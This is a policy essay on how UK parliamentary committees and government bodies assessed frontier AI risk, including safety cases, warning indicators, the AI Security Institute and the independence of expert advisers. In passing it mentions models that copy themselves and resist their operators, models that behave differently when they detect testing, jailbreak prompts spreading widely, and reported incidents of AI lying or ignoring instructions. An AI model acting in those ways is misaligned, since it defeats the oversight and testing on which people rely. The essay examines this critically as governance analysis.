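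She gave no reason for this, and it does not answer Lipsey's point about improbable events. Even a one-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone in Britain amounts to nearly 700 deaths on average. To set such a risk aside altogether, Hall would have needed grounds for thinking it was far smaller than that, and in the same answer she called hypothetical existential risks "possible".

Hall's argument about priorities was better. Facial recognition was a mature technology that the country had still not regulated, and deepfakes were already a threat to democracy. Lawmakers could see what these technologies did and decide what to forbid. Hall thought that ministers had started focusing too narrowly on safety and security risks after the open letters of spring 2023. She thought that work was worthwhile but worried that it left out other needs, such as training people whose jobs AI might threaten. She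 also wanted Britain to help lead a debate about governing AI globally, so she was not asking the government to ignore the longer term.

At the same hearing, Muffy Calder asked the committee to separate new risks from existing ones that AI might amplify or reduce. Her example was cheating. Students could always pay someone to write an essay, but universities had ways to find out. ChatGPT made cheating free, and it became rampant. ChatGPT also created a problem she had not thought of before. Honest students now worried that their universities would accuse them of cheating, because staff could not easily tell who had cheated.

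The distinction is useful because the two kinds of risk need different responses. When AI amplifies an old risk, a law against the harm and an organisation that deals with it usually exist already, though the organisation may need more staff or better tools. The police and banks, for example, already deal with fraud that uses a cloned voice. A new risk may have neither a law nor an organisation. No existing body has the job of stopping a program that copies itself from one computer to another and resists its operators. By Calder's test, Russell's machine with a badly chosen objective is a new risk, while the accidental nuclear war he described is an old one that chatbots might make more likely.

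The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee used written evidence from universities to describe the risks that language models amplify. It cited a joint submission from Jeffrey Howard, a political philosopher at University College London (UCL), Marc Stears, also of UCL, and Beatriz Kira of Sussex when it described mass-produced disinformation and deepfakes that even experts struggle to identify. It also cited evidence on these risks from the Alan Turing Institute and two fact-checking and disinformation specialists. It cited the Surrey Institute for People-Centred Artificial Intelligence on how models that make things up can misinform people without anyone intending it.

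Although other university evidence led it towards caution, the committee cited the Oxford Internet Institute, along with Google, Meta, Microsoft and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in support of rules that encourage responsible innovation rather than stifle it.

### Could a regulator license a language model like a reactor?

Russell's most concrete proposal was to put AI developers under an obligation similar to that of nuclear power companies. Before a company may build a nuclear plant, it must show the regulator that its design will fail no more than once in 10 million years. Russell doubted that any AI developer could guarantee, for example, that its model would not replicate itself. He thought the government should first decide what safety requires and then leave developers to meet it, because rules based on what developers could already do might demand "very little".

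One objection is that nobody can state a failure rate for a general-purpose model. Engineers could not establish one by testing alone even for a reactor. To be 95% confident that a design fails less than once in 10 million years, they would need to observe about 30 million reactor-years without a failure, which would take 400 reactors 75,000 years. Instead, they work out which combinations of faults could cause an accident, estimate how often each part fails, and calculate the chance of each combination.

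A language model does not divide into parts in this way. It contains billions of numerical weights, and John McDermid, who has spent much of his career on safety-critical systems, told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that he would learn nothing by looking at them. A language model also has no single purpose. McDermid gave the example of a model that recommends treatment for sepsis in adults and might give the wrong advice on a children's ward. A general-purpose model is used in a great many such settings, and its developer never hears about most of them.

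Russell also pointed out that if seagulls fly into an aircraft's engine, other seagulls around the world do not start doing the same thing, but when someone finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, thousands of people can copy it within hours. The number of failures then depends on how many people are trying to cause them, so it is hard to predict from the average failure rate in ordinary use.

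The methods for testing language models were also immature. In its submission, *RSS Evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee Inquiry* (2023), the Royal Statistical Society, a learned society, said that benchmarks were too narrow, test data did not represent real language, and researchers used different criteria, so outsiders could not compare their results. The society wanted £10 million for a national centre to improve evaluation, and cited the NHS programme for assessing health technologies, set up in 1993, as a precedent.

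The best reply to the objection is that a regulator can demand proof of safety without demanding a number. Russell's own list of "red lines" for AI takes this approach. Developers would have to show that a model does not copy itself, break into other computers, disclose national secrets or help terrorists build biological weapons. They could not release a model that did any of these things in testing, and they would have to recall one that did so after release, as regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. These limits would also have provided some of the warning signs that Angela McLean later told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee were missing.

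Testing for red lines is not enough either, because a model that behaves well in a million tests may still misbehave in use. McDermid called testing before release "necessary but far from sufficient" and described what other industries add to it. The most important addition is a *safety case*, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The idea goes back to serious accidents such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

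For self-replication, a developer might argue in its safety case that the model lacks the necessary skills, that it has no access to its own weights, and that a separate monitoring system would detect an attempt. A regulator could examine each claim and refuse permission if the evidence was poor. This is a lower standard than the guarantee Russell asked about. No developer could honestly have given that guarantee, so requiring it would in practice have banned every large model.

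Developers and users could also divide the work. A developer can make the case about dangers that are much the same everywhere, such as self-replication. A hospital that wants advice about sepsis from a model knows its own patients, and would have to make the case for that use.

McDermid thought other lessons from engineering would carry over to AI, some more easily than others. Many unsafe systems he had seen were bad ideas from the start, so he wanted reviews at the concept stage. Aircraft designers prevent any single fault from causing a disaster by having several different components do the same job and comparing the results. McDermid thought this was possible for AI but said researchers had hardly explored it. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, in which case their agreement proves little.

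Finding out why a system failed would be harder still. When Britain's air traffic control system shut down in 2014, its designers found the fault in 45 minutes because they had built the software so that they could analyse it. If they had simply restarted it, it would have failed again in the same way. McDermid said that nobody yet knew how to diagnose language models in this way. He was particularly worried about hallucinations, since people are more likely to act on a wrong answer if it sounds plausible.

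He wanted different rules for different uses. Where people could quickly detect a problem and put it right, for example by paying compensation, he was willing to let a company release its product and correct it later. Where a failure could kill someone, he wanted the product approved before release. He didn't mention extinction, but by his test it would be the clearest case for prior approval, because nobody would be left to correct the failure.

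McDermid also disagreed that testing would protect the biggest companies. He pointed to the NCAP crash tests, whose published ratings lead car makers to compete on safety. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, a company that favours open models, warned at the same hearing that only a few developers could afford the tests if they became too onerous. Both could be right, depending on who pays for the tests.

The nuclear analogy is hardest to apply to models that anyone can download. Stowell asked how testing before release could work if other people then retrained the model. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts many such models, replied that her company could remove one from its platform. But removal does not delete the copies people have already made, and a government cannot recall those from thousands of private computers the way it can order an airline to ground its aircraft. A user who retrains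 a copy may also undo the safeguards on which the developer's safety case relied.

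## What the Lords committee recommended and how the government replied

Russell's red lines and McDermid's safety cases both depend on knowing what to measure. At the Communications and Digital Select Committee's last public hearing, on 28 November 2023, Baroness Fraser asked Angela McLean whether Britain had credible warning indicators for AI, like those it has for pandemics. McLean replied, "We cannot have those yet."

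A *warning indicator* is a measurable sign, agreed in advance, that a danger is getting closer. In a disease outbreak, for example, epidemiologists estimate how many people each patient infects on average. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection produces about 11 new cases if that number is 0.8 and nearly 5,800 if it is 1.5. The number is a useful warning because epidemiologists agree on how to estimate it and know that an outbreak grows when it is above one.

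### Pandemics, medicines and AI

McLean could explain how a case of swine flu becomes a pandemic, but she had no comparable "engineer's description" of an AI catastrophe. Lord Griffiths suggested nuclear physics as a parallel, but McLean thought it was too well understood to compare with AI, because scientists can describe each step of its use with an equation.

She also wanted AI researchers to adopt stricter methods. She said that in most sciences it is shameful to publish an experiment that others cannot reproduce, but that AI research had no such tradition. Reproducibility matters for warning indicators because a government can hardly act on a danger sign that one laboratory finds and another doesn't. McLean thought researchers were better at measuring misinformation, but not very good at measuring how accurate the models were.

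Her other comparison was with medicines. Many work although nobody knows why, and regulators have other ways to make sure they are safe enough. Researchers test a new drug in a test tube, then usually on animals, then on a very small number of people. AISI did not yet have equivalents for any of these tests and was still working out what those equivalents might be.

The two comparisons lead to different research programmes. If AI is like a pandemic, scientists need to understand how a catastrophe would unfold before they can recognise its early stages. If it is like a medicine, they need much less of that understanding, because doctors can stop a trial when too many patients fall ill, even if they don't know the cause. McLean added that people had argued vigorously to her that medicines were a bad model for regulating AI. One difficulty is that a developer can retrain a model after testing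 it, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. A model may also behave differently during a test if it detects that it is being tested.

### How the committee ranked the risks

In its February 2024 report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee used the scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies.

| Level | Economic damage (pounds) | Deaths | Casualties |
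|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |
| Significant | Billions | 201 to 1,000 | 400 to 2,000 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41 to 200 | 81 to 400 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9 to 40 | 18 to 80 |
| Minor | Millions | 1 to 8 | 1 to 17 |

The committee treated existential risk separately, but "catastrophic" still covers everything from a disaster that kills 1,001 people to one that kills millions.

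The committee expected that over the next three years language models would mainly make existing crimes easier, with minor to moderate effects. It named cyberattacks, terrorism, images of child sexual abuse, and disinformation. A Russian organisation had spent at least $10 million on disinformation aimed at the 2016 American election. In evidence to the committee, Lyric Jain of Logically estimated that a private individual could now produce comparable material for $1,000.

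The committee judged that catastrophic risks were unlikely within three years but that nobody could rule them out. It described three plausible routes to catastrophe. A model might help someone release a biological or chemical agent. More advanced models might become destructive cyber tools that improve and copy themselves. A model built into the electricity or water supply might suddenly fail, and engineers might struggle to repair a system whose workings they could not inspect.

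The committee itself came close to giving an engineer's description of the biological route. It cited evidence that models could already identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm. An attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably sophisticated facilities, and each of these obstacles could be the basis of an indicator. For instance, researchers could measure whether novices using a model complete a laboratory procedure more often than novices using a search engine. The gap McLean described was wider for loss of control because nobody could list the obstacles with the same confidence.

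The committee's evidence for the forecast of catastrophic risk was thin. The footnote cites the hearing with Russell and Blunsom and five written submissions. Three came from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, which build or sell the models, and the other two from DSIT and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The committee cited an internet forum post about a rumoured breakthrough at OpenAI for the possibility of much more capable cyber tools.

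The committee thought it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within ten. University evidence is more prominent in this part of the report. The committee quoted Blunsom and Russell, and cited researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute who thought that current capabilities were "meaningfully different" from those an existential threat would require. It also mentioned surveys in which people in the industry gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. None of this evidence is a ten-year forecast of existential risk, and Russell had declined to say that the missing research would take more than 20 years.

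The committee's wording closely resembles the probability yardstick that GO-Science had printed in its paper, although the committee did not say it was using that yardstick. On that scale "highly likely" means 80 to 90%, which would leave a 10 to 20% chance of an existential disaster within ten years. Yet in the same paragraph the committee called the risk a "remote chance", which means 5% or less. It probably meant the lower figure, because it told ministers not to be distracted by the risk, and that would be strange advice if the chance of a global catastrophe within a decade were one in ten.

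### From an answer to a recommendation

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee quoted McLean's answer about indicators and later concluded that there were none for a "rapid and uncontrollable escalation of capabilities" leading to catastrophe. It said this "intelligence blind spot" was no cause for panic but deserved sober consideration. It recommended that AISI publicly assess, as an immediate priority, the "engineering pathways" to a catastrophe and the warning signs of one, and that plans for reducing the danger follow.

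The phrase "engineering pathways" is so close to McLean's wording that her evidence almost certainly shaped the recommendation. The idea also had other sources. Fraser had introduced the term "indicators" in her question, and OpenAI had told the committee in writing that scientific measurement of frontier risks was still at an early stage. McLean had also said that AISI was already working on better descriptions of what might go wrong. The committee added an urgent, public request for those descriptions.

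Other scientists also influenced the report. Russell had complained that developers tried to make existing systems safe instead of building safe systems from the start. The committee asked AISI for ways to encourage systems that are "safe by design". It also reported McDermid's view that methods for diagnosing faults in language models should be a research priority, but did not turn this into a recommendation on catastrophic risk.

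Michael Wooldridge's influence is harder to trace. He was the committee's specialist adviser, an outside expert helping with a single inquiry. Such advisers typically suggest witnesses and questions, explain technical evidence and comment on drafts. They have no vote, and the members alone are responsible for the report. When Lord Lipsey asked McLean whether a skilled user could tell that a model was making things up, she said she thought not and suggested he ask the specialist adviser.

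Lord Griffiths later recalled that Wooldridge had urged members at the outset to look at the subject positively and not dwell on the negatives, and that he himself had disagreed. The committee went on to call for "a more positive vision". That fits Wooldridge's advice, but several witnesses had argued for the same thing, and members may have agreed with them regardless of what he said.

### Did a low risk justify a low priority?

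The committee wrote in its executive summary that concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers". It was milder in the chapter on risk, where it hoped that such concerns would decline as understanding grew and accepted that the government had a duty to monitor all eventualities.

The committee argued that systems capable of such harm did not exist and were almost certainly more than three years away, and that experts disagreed about whether they would ever exist. It said that fraud, abuse images and disinformation were already doing damage, and that Britain might miss the economic benefits of AI. It therefore concluded that ministers should concentrate on present harms and opportunities.

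The argument is weakest where it infers the priority of research from the three-year forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that scientists need eight years to learn how to control a dangerous system. If they start now, they finish in year eight, and if they wait three years, they finish in year 11. A danger in year two would arrive before either programme finished, and one in year 20 would arrive after both had. Waiting does harm only if the danger arrives between years eight and 11, so the chance of disaster in the first three years is almost irrelevant to the decision. If the chance of the danger arriving were 2% in each year between years eight and 11, waiting would add roughly 6 percentage points to the chance of meeting it unprepared.

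One argument for the committee's position is that research done too early may address the wrong problems, and scientists who waited for better models might learn more in one year than earlier researchers had in three. Early research would also take scarce experts away from work on cloned voices or election deepfakes.

This is a good reason to keep a research programme small at first, but not to postpone work on indicators, which would help the government decide when to expand the programme. The committee partly accepted this, since it wanted indicators of catastrophic risk immediately. But it drew too sharp a line between catastrophic and existential risk. Its report treats a program that improves and copies itself as a catastrophic risk, but such a program would also be a step towards the loss of control that the committee discussed under existential risk. Much of the research would be useful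 for both kinds of risk.

### The government's reply

DSIT rejected the committee's findings in a statement on the day the report came out. Four days later, Donelan appeared before the Communications and Digital Select Committee, where Baroness Harding asked which risks AISI should act on at once and which were for research that might matter in 50 years. Donelan called this "the wrong positioning". She said nobody knew when some of the risks would arrive, and that with new models on the way it might be two years or two months. Her official Emran Mian said the department resisted the terms "near-term" and "long-term" for the same reason.

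Donelan had found a weakness in the committee's position, because a ranking by date depends on the dates being accurate. But she then said that the government needed to prioritise all the categories of risk, which gives no guidance on how to divide a limited budget between them. Harding asked whether the agencies that deal with these harms had received more money, and Donelan pointed to £10 million for regulators' skills and support.

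Donelan (2024) sent the full response with a letter dated 17 April, and the committee published it on 2 May. She answered the committee's 14 conclusions and recommendations on risk together, so it is hard to tell which ones the government accepted. A new Central AI Risk Function in DSIT was compiling a register of AI risks, both immediate and catastrophic, and aligning it with the government's classified assessment of national security risks. AISI would test models for misuse, loss of control and societal harm. The international scientific report would bring together the research.

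These activities all relate to warning indicators, but Donelan did not mention the indicators or commit AISI to publishing its assessment of the pathways. A risk register records what might go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, but it need not include signs that a risk is getting closer.

The committee had also called it naive to rely on voluntary promises from a few companies, and wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models. Donelan agreed that every country would eventually need binding rules, but would not "rush to regulate" before the government understood the risks better. The missing indicators therefore mattered more than she acknowledged, because a government that is waiting for evidence before it legislates needs to know what evidence would be enough.

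Stowell (2024) replied on 2 May without mentioning them either. She wrote about copyright, the balance between safety and opportunity, competition, and university funding. She called the government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating" and compared a few failed roundtables with the roughly £400 million that ministers had allocated to AISI. Donelan's letter gave AISI's funding as £100 million. UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report* called in its headline for more action on copyright and market competition.

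In a further letter of 16 May, Donelan (2024) answered Stowell's points and repeated that AISI was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. By then neither side was discussing the assessment that the committee had called an immediate priority three months earlier, so the government never had to say whether it accepted the recommendation. Stowell had perhaps concentrated on the subjects where she thought she could still persuade ministers.

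### The debate of November 2024

Labour was in government by the time peers debated the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report on 21 November 2024. In her opening speech, Stowell said Britain needed "better early warning indicators" for biological attacks, destructive cyber weapons and failures of critical infrastructure, particularly as AI systems became more able to act by themselves. She then argued that the greatest danger was failing to seize AI's opportunities.

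The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Strasburger thought the committee was far too relaxed about existential risk. It had given the subject seven of its report's 259 paragraphs and ended them by hoping that concern would decline, which he was not willing to rely on. He quoted Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had compared precautions against global disasters to fire insurance. Insurers can price a fire policy because they know roughly how often houses burn down, but nobody has comparable figures for AI. Research on indicators is one of the few ways to get closer to them.

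Griffiths shared Strasburger's worry. He recalled conversations with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany was no longer developing an atomic bomb. Griffiths wanted people from inside AI research, such as Geoffrey Hinton, to warn the public in the same way. Lord Knight, who joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed that catastrophe was not imminent but thought the risk still needed regulation.

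Patrick Vallance, McLean's predecessor as chief scientific adviser, replied as science minister. He described the range of expert opinion, from Yann LeCun of Meta, who considered fears of a threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", to Hinton, who wanted the world to confront the danger, with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind between them. His account of the disagreement was accurate, but Strasburger had asked what the government was doing about the risk.

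Vallance said that the Central AI Risk Function would monitor AI risks continuously and that, in the long term, it had to consider whether "autonomous harm" would emerge, and over what time. He also promised legislation for the few companies building the most advanced models, and noted that AISI had that week published a detailed report on its tests of a new Anthropic model. He did not take up Stowell's request for early warning indicators, although they would be the natural way to answer his question about autonomous harm.

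### What has become of the indicators

AISI has done extensive testing since then, and had covered more than 30 advanced models by the time it wrote *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies until it published the full report in December 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people among the areas the report covers. That list includes two of the committee's three routes to catastrophe but omits the failure of critical infrastructure.

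According to the UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the findings put "hard numbers" behind a discussion that had often been speculative. McLean had asked for such numbers, but they can serve as warning indicators only once people agree what level should worry them.

By 2026 the AI Security Institute had found that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete by themselves was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was speeding up. If models could manage one-hour tasks today and experts considered 40-hour tasks dangerous, models would be a little over five doublings from the danger level, or about 21 months if each doubling took four months. Officials could plan around that date, and bring it forward if progress sped up. Without an agreed danger level, officials know that models are improving quickly but not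 how much time they have.

AISI also runs simulations in which a model has to carry out a cyberattack in several stages. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one from start to finish. Such a result is closer to an indicator, because success is a definite event and the simulation resembles the harm people fear. In McLean's medical comparison, the short cyber tasks are like test-tube experiments and the simulated attacks are more like animal studies. But AI has no equivalent of the careful first trial on a handful of people, because companies can release a model to millions of users at once.

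In July 2026, the Loss of Control Observatory, which the British government funds, recorded more than 300 reports of AI systems escaping users' control, lying or ignoring instructions, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The count is a good reason to investigate but a poor measure of danger, because it can rise when more people use AI agents or when more of them report problems.

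Ministers now describe AISI's work in language close to the committee's. In a February 2026 written answer (Parallel Parliament), Baroness Lloyd called monitoring AI capabilities necessary to prepare for the risks. In the Lords exchange on superintelligent AI in which Clement-Jones took part, the government said the emerging risks AISI helps to identify would include "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence". But AISI does not appear to have published the assessment the committee requested, which would set out the steps to a catastrophe, the signs of each step and the level at which someone should act.

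AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI sees "significant limitations" in today's safety methods and thinks nobody has reliably shown that they would still hold up on more capable models. The next day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

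The committee's three-year forecast runs to February 2027 and has held up so far. AI has made existing crimes easier, and nobody has attributed a catastrophe on the scale described in the committee's table to a language model. But research into whether more powerful systems are safe is still unfinished after nearly three years, which is a good reason to have started it before the danger was closer.

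## Which experts were asked, and how independent they were

The 2023 forecasts of frontier AI risk were based on very little evidence, so ministers and peers depended on the judgement of the people they asked. How far to trust that judgement depends partly on whether the advisers stood to gain from their advice and whether officials heard from enough kinds of adviser, two concerns that critics often failed to separate.

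An adviser is *independent* on a question if they neither gain nor lose from the answer they give. *Range* is the spread of disciplines and opinions across a group of advisers. Ten computer scientists with permanent university jobs and no company shares might all be independent, but they would have little to say about employment law. A panel of an AI executive, a union official and a novelist would have more range, though each member would have a stake in the outcome.

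### The names on the GO-Science list

The UK government thanked 50 people by name in the acknowledgements of *Future risks of frontier AI*, along with four national research bodies and officials from 18 public bodies. The table sorts the 50 people by the posts printed beside their names, so it doesn't show any other work they did. Emeritus professors and hospital doctors with a university post count as university staff.

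| Posts listed | People |
|---|---|
| University, no company | 25 |
| University and company | 3 |
| Alan Turing Institute only | 3 |
| Company, no university | 12 |
| Other | 7 |

The Alan Turing Institute is the national institute for data science and AI. The "other" group contains two analysts from the OECD, three people from bodies that fund or support innovation, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security, and a policy adviser at the non-profit Apollo Research.

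Of the 50 people named, 25 had a university post and no company post listed, and 15 worked for a company. Seven of those 15 were at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

An expert's university post is only a rough guide to their interests. Geoffrey Hinton counts as a university contributor because GO-Science listed him as an emeritus professor at Toronto, but he had worked at Google until that spring. GO-Science listed John McDermid as a professor at York. When he gave evidence to the Communications and Digital Select Committee two weeks after the paper came out, the committee also listed him as chairman of Rapita Systems, which sells tools for checking safety-critical software.

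Michael Wooldridge's case is similar. GO-Science listed his posts at Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute. But as specialist adviser to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, he also had to declare that he advised a start-up called RocketPhone and sat on the scientific advisory board of Mind Foundry, an AI company. Moving McDermid and Wooldridge to the row for people with both kinds of post would raise the number with company roles from 15 to 17. Others on the list may have had unpublished interests.

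Wooldridge held a post at the Turing Institute, which gave evidence to the inquiry. The committee said he had agreed with the institute not to disclose information about the inquiry, and to avoid policy work on its main topics until it ended. Mind Foundry also sent written evidence, but the committee described no similar arrangement for that company. It did record that Wooldridge had declared relevant interests throughout and had mainly given technical advice.

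The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation disclosed more than this. Its *CDEI Advisory Board* (2020) was a public register of its outside advisers' interests, which officials updated as members joined. The UK government disclosed less when it thanked the eight reviewers of its discussion paper for the summit without giving their employers. Readers who did not recognise the names could not have known that three of the reviewers worked for companies that build or distribute AI models: Sara Hooker at Cohere, William Isaac at Google DeepMind and Irene Solaiman at Hugging Face.

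### Two jobs at once

The people who knew most about frontier models in 2023 usually worked for the companies that built them. Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that brilliant academics had left universities for private companies because the companies could pay for the computing power. He named Hassabis, Shane Legg of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Excluding everyone with a commercial interest would have excluded most of the people who had trained a frontier model. Consulting scientists with both university and company posts can help with this difficulty, but more on some questions than on others.

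GO-Science listed Phil Blunsom's posts at both Oxford and Cohere. The Communications and Digital Select Committee's witness list gave only his Cohere post. It also listed Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice-president at Google DeepMind, only by his company post. The company label was arguably more useful to members of the Lords, since Blunsom's stake in the subject came from Cohere.

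Blunsom's commercial interest in Cohere matters more on some questions than others. He warned people against relying on language models for medical treatment, a possible use of Cohere's own product, so his interest gives no reason to doubt that warning. His support for leaving AI to existing regulators and his wish for clearer intellectual property rules need more scrutiny, because Cohere could gain from both. They may still be good advice, but a reader would want to hear it from an independent source as well.

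Yarin Gal, the Taskforce's research director, had no such conflict as far as his listed posts show, because his second employer was the government. This made him independent, at least on paper, of the companies whose models he tested, but less independent of ministers. A government research team also has reasons to find its subject important, since it would have trouble justifying its next budget if it reported that frontier models were harmless. University researchers face a weaker version of the same pressure, because a centre that studies existential risk or bias will find it easier to raise money if people worry about that problem.

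Neil Lawrence is the hardest to classify. He is the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, a chair that DeepMind paid to create, and was previously a director at Amazon for three years. He also held government appointments for years. In September 2023 he told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that he was speaking independently and that he tried to advise the government as an "honest broker".

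His evidence supports him. He said that big technology companies wanted to keep their systems closed to avoid competition, and warned of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". These companies included Google, which owns DeepMind. He showed independence on this subject by criticising the industry that paid for his chair. A donation could still have subtler effects that a single hearing would not reveal, such as influencing which problems a department chooses to study.

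### Regulatory capture and groupthink

*Regulatory capture* happens when an official body that should serve the public comes to serve the industry it oversees. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought this could happen through lobbying, or because officials who lack technical knowledge rely on a few private experts. It was also worried about *groupthink*, in which one view dominates and nobody systematically challenges it. It cited an earlier parliamentary report on the lessons of the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war for this definition.

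Capture happens mainly when advisers lack independence. A committee of professors with no financial interests could still fall into groupthink and agree on a mistake if its range of views were too narrow.

Capture can happen even when everyone is honest. Suppose the government makes every developer pay for a $5 million safety test. Ben Brooks of Stability AI told the committee that GPT-4 had cost something like $100 million to develop, so the test would add 5% to the cost of a model that size. It would double the cost of a small company's $5 million model. A researcher at a large company may sincerely support the test, and may be right to, but the rule would still protect their employer from competition.

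The opposite advice can be self-interested too. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned the committee that speculation about AI risk might help large companies form a "government-protected cartel". The firm invests in their smaller rivals, so it would naturally dislike rules that protect large companies. The committee noted that companies had begun to organise on both sides. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic led the Frontier Model Forum, while Meta and IBM backed an alliance in favour of open science.

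Of the 15 contributors on the GO-Science list with company posts, 11 worked for members of the Frontier Model Forum. IBM and Stability AI, which favoured open models, had one each, and Meta had none. Most of the experts GO-Science consulted did not expect open models to catch up with the leading laboratories. That forecast would have suited the laboratories, but it has been correct so far. The imbalance was a reason to check the forecast with people who favoured open models, though a poor reason to reject it.

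When Lord Hall of Birkenhead asked about gaps in the government's expert advice, Angela McLean told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that opinion on AI's dangers did not divide between companies and universities. The public record supports her view. Among university professors, Stuart Russell of Berkeley wanted binding limits on AI to prevent a catastrophe, while Wendy Hall of Southampton was sure that AI would not wipe out humanity in our lifetimes. In industry, Hassabis signed the statement on extinction, while Yann LeCun of Meta ridiculed such fears.

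Money may still have had an influence. If companies' interests differ, they can produce disagreement within industry as easily as agreement. Many academics also have company income, former company employers or sponsored chairs, so comparing them with company staff does not cleanly isolate the effect of money. McLean attributed the variety of opinion to there being "not that much evidence", but interests can also influence opinion most when the evidence rules out little.

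McLean wanted regulators to exchange staff with the companies they regulate, because regulators struggled to attract people who understood AI. Baroness Stowell objected that this could compromise their independence. McLean did not deny it, but said regulators needed qualified people so much that the government should find ways to manage the risk. She also knew very able people who had spent most of their careers regulating medicines for much less than a drug company would have paid them. If AI regulators could recruit people like that, they would need fewer exchanges.

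The committee's remedies were mostly about process. It recommended that DSIT and regulators appoint people to attack their proposals before adopting them, known as red teaming. It also wanted them to measure how new rules affect competition, train officials in the technology and publish draft standards for comment. When it asked Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, what his department was doing about capture, he talked about removing barriers for smaller companies and offered no new safeguards.

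The committee looked closely at Hogarth, who had invested in AI companies before he became chair. He said that he and DSIT's most senior official had reviewed every investment and that he had sold those that conflicted with the unpaid job. The committee found no suggestion of a link between his investments and government policy. But DSIT had published little about the sales and had set no deadline for confirming publicly that they were complete. The committee wanted a public statement within six months of any such appointment.

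### Who appeared more than once

If the same few people advise through every channel, a minister may mistake one opinion for several. The table lists everyone who appears in more than one of four groups: the named contributors to the GO-Science paper, the reviewers of the DSIT discussion paper, the Taskforce's advisory board, and the Lords committee's witnesses and specialist adviser.

| Person | GO-Science paper | DSIT reviewers | Taskforce board | Lords inquiry |
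|---|---|---|---|---|
| John McDermid | yes | yes | | yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | | yes | yes | |
| Paul Christiano | | yes | yes | |
| Alex van Someren | yes | | yes | |
| Phil Blunsom | yes | | | yes |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | yes | | | yes |
| Ben Brooks | yes | | | yes |
| Michael Wooldridge | yes | | | yes (adviser) |
| Irene Solaiman | | yes | | yes |

The four groups contain 97 different people. Only these nine appear more than once, and none appears in all four. On these figures, the advice did not all come from a tiny circle.

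McDermid advised on both the DSIT paper and the Lords report, so any similar warnings about testing in the two may not be separate confirmations. Bengio and Christiano, who both took the danger of losing control of AI very seriously, commented on the DSIT paper while advising DSIT's Taskforce. The same review panel included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, so DSIT did not consult only people who shared their concern.

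The table also says nothing about range. Ninety-seven people can have very similar training.

### The boards that closed

Before the Taskforce, the government's main source of outside advice on AI was the AI Council. The UK government's *AI Council* lists university researchers, including Lawrence, Hall and Nick Jennings of Loughborough, alongside Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind, Marc Warner of the AI company Faculty, and people from the NHS and a charitable foundation. Minutes of the AI Council (2023) show that it was still meeting on 21 June 2023, and list both Camrose and the technology secretary.

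In March, the White Paper said that ministers would review the council's role. On 7 July, the UK government (2023) announced that the council members' terms were over and that a wider group of experts would advise it in future. When asked in October why the council had ended, the minister Paul Scully said the new arrangement would "expand the diversity of input", according to Parallel Parliament.

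The advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation closed on 9 September, two days after Hogarth announced the Taskforce's board. The Record reported that when ministers created the centre in 2018, they suggested it might become an independent body with legal powers to scrutinise how the public sector uses algorithms. The centre's board dealt with issues that affect most people more directly than the risk of extinction, such as software that predicts welfare fraud.

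When the Bishop of Oxford asked what the government planned for the centre, Camrose replied that it would use a broader pool of expertise "from across the Department" (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2023). Taken literally, that means replacing outside advisers with the department's own people. A DSIT spokesperson used the same phrase in Computing's *UK government disbands independent AI and data ethics advisory board*, but added that the department would also seek the views of former board members. Even so, officials can choose whom to consult from an informal pool and when, whereas a board with its own chair can raise subjects that officials would rather avoid.

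Hall told the Communications and Digital Select Committee on 17 October that no independent advisory board was now taking AI issues to the government. She had been a member of the AI Council but no longer received official updates. She believed she was still the government's AI skills champion, but nobody had told her either way. She wanted a new council to "hold the Government's feet to the fire", though she acknowledged, "I would say that, of course".

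The old boards were independent of ministers but not of commercial interests. The AI Council had members from DeepMind and Faculty, and the last minutes of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023) record apologies for absence from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The old boards were not obviously more independent of industry than the Taskforce's board, which had no one from an AI company when Hogarth announced it.

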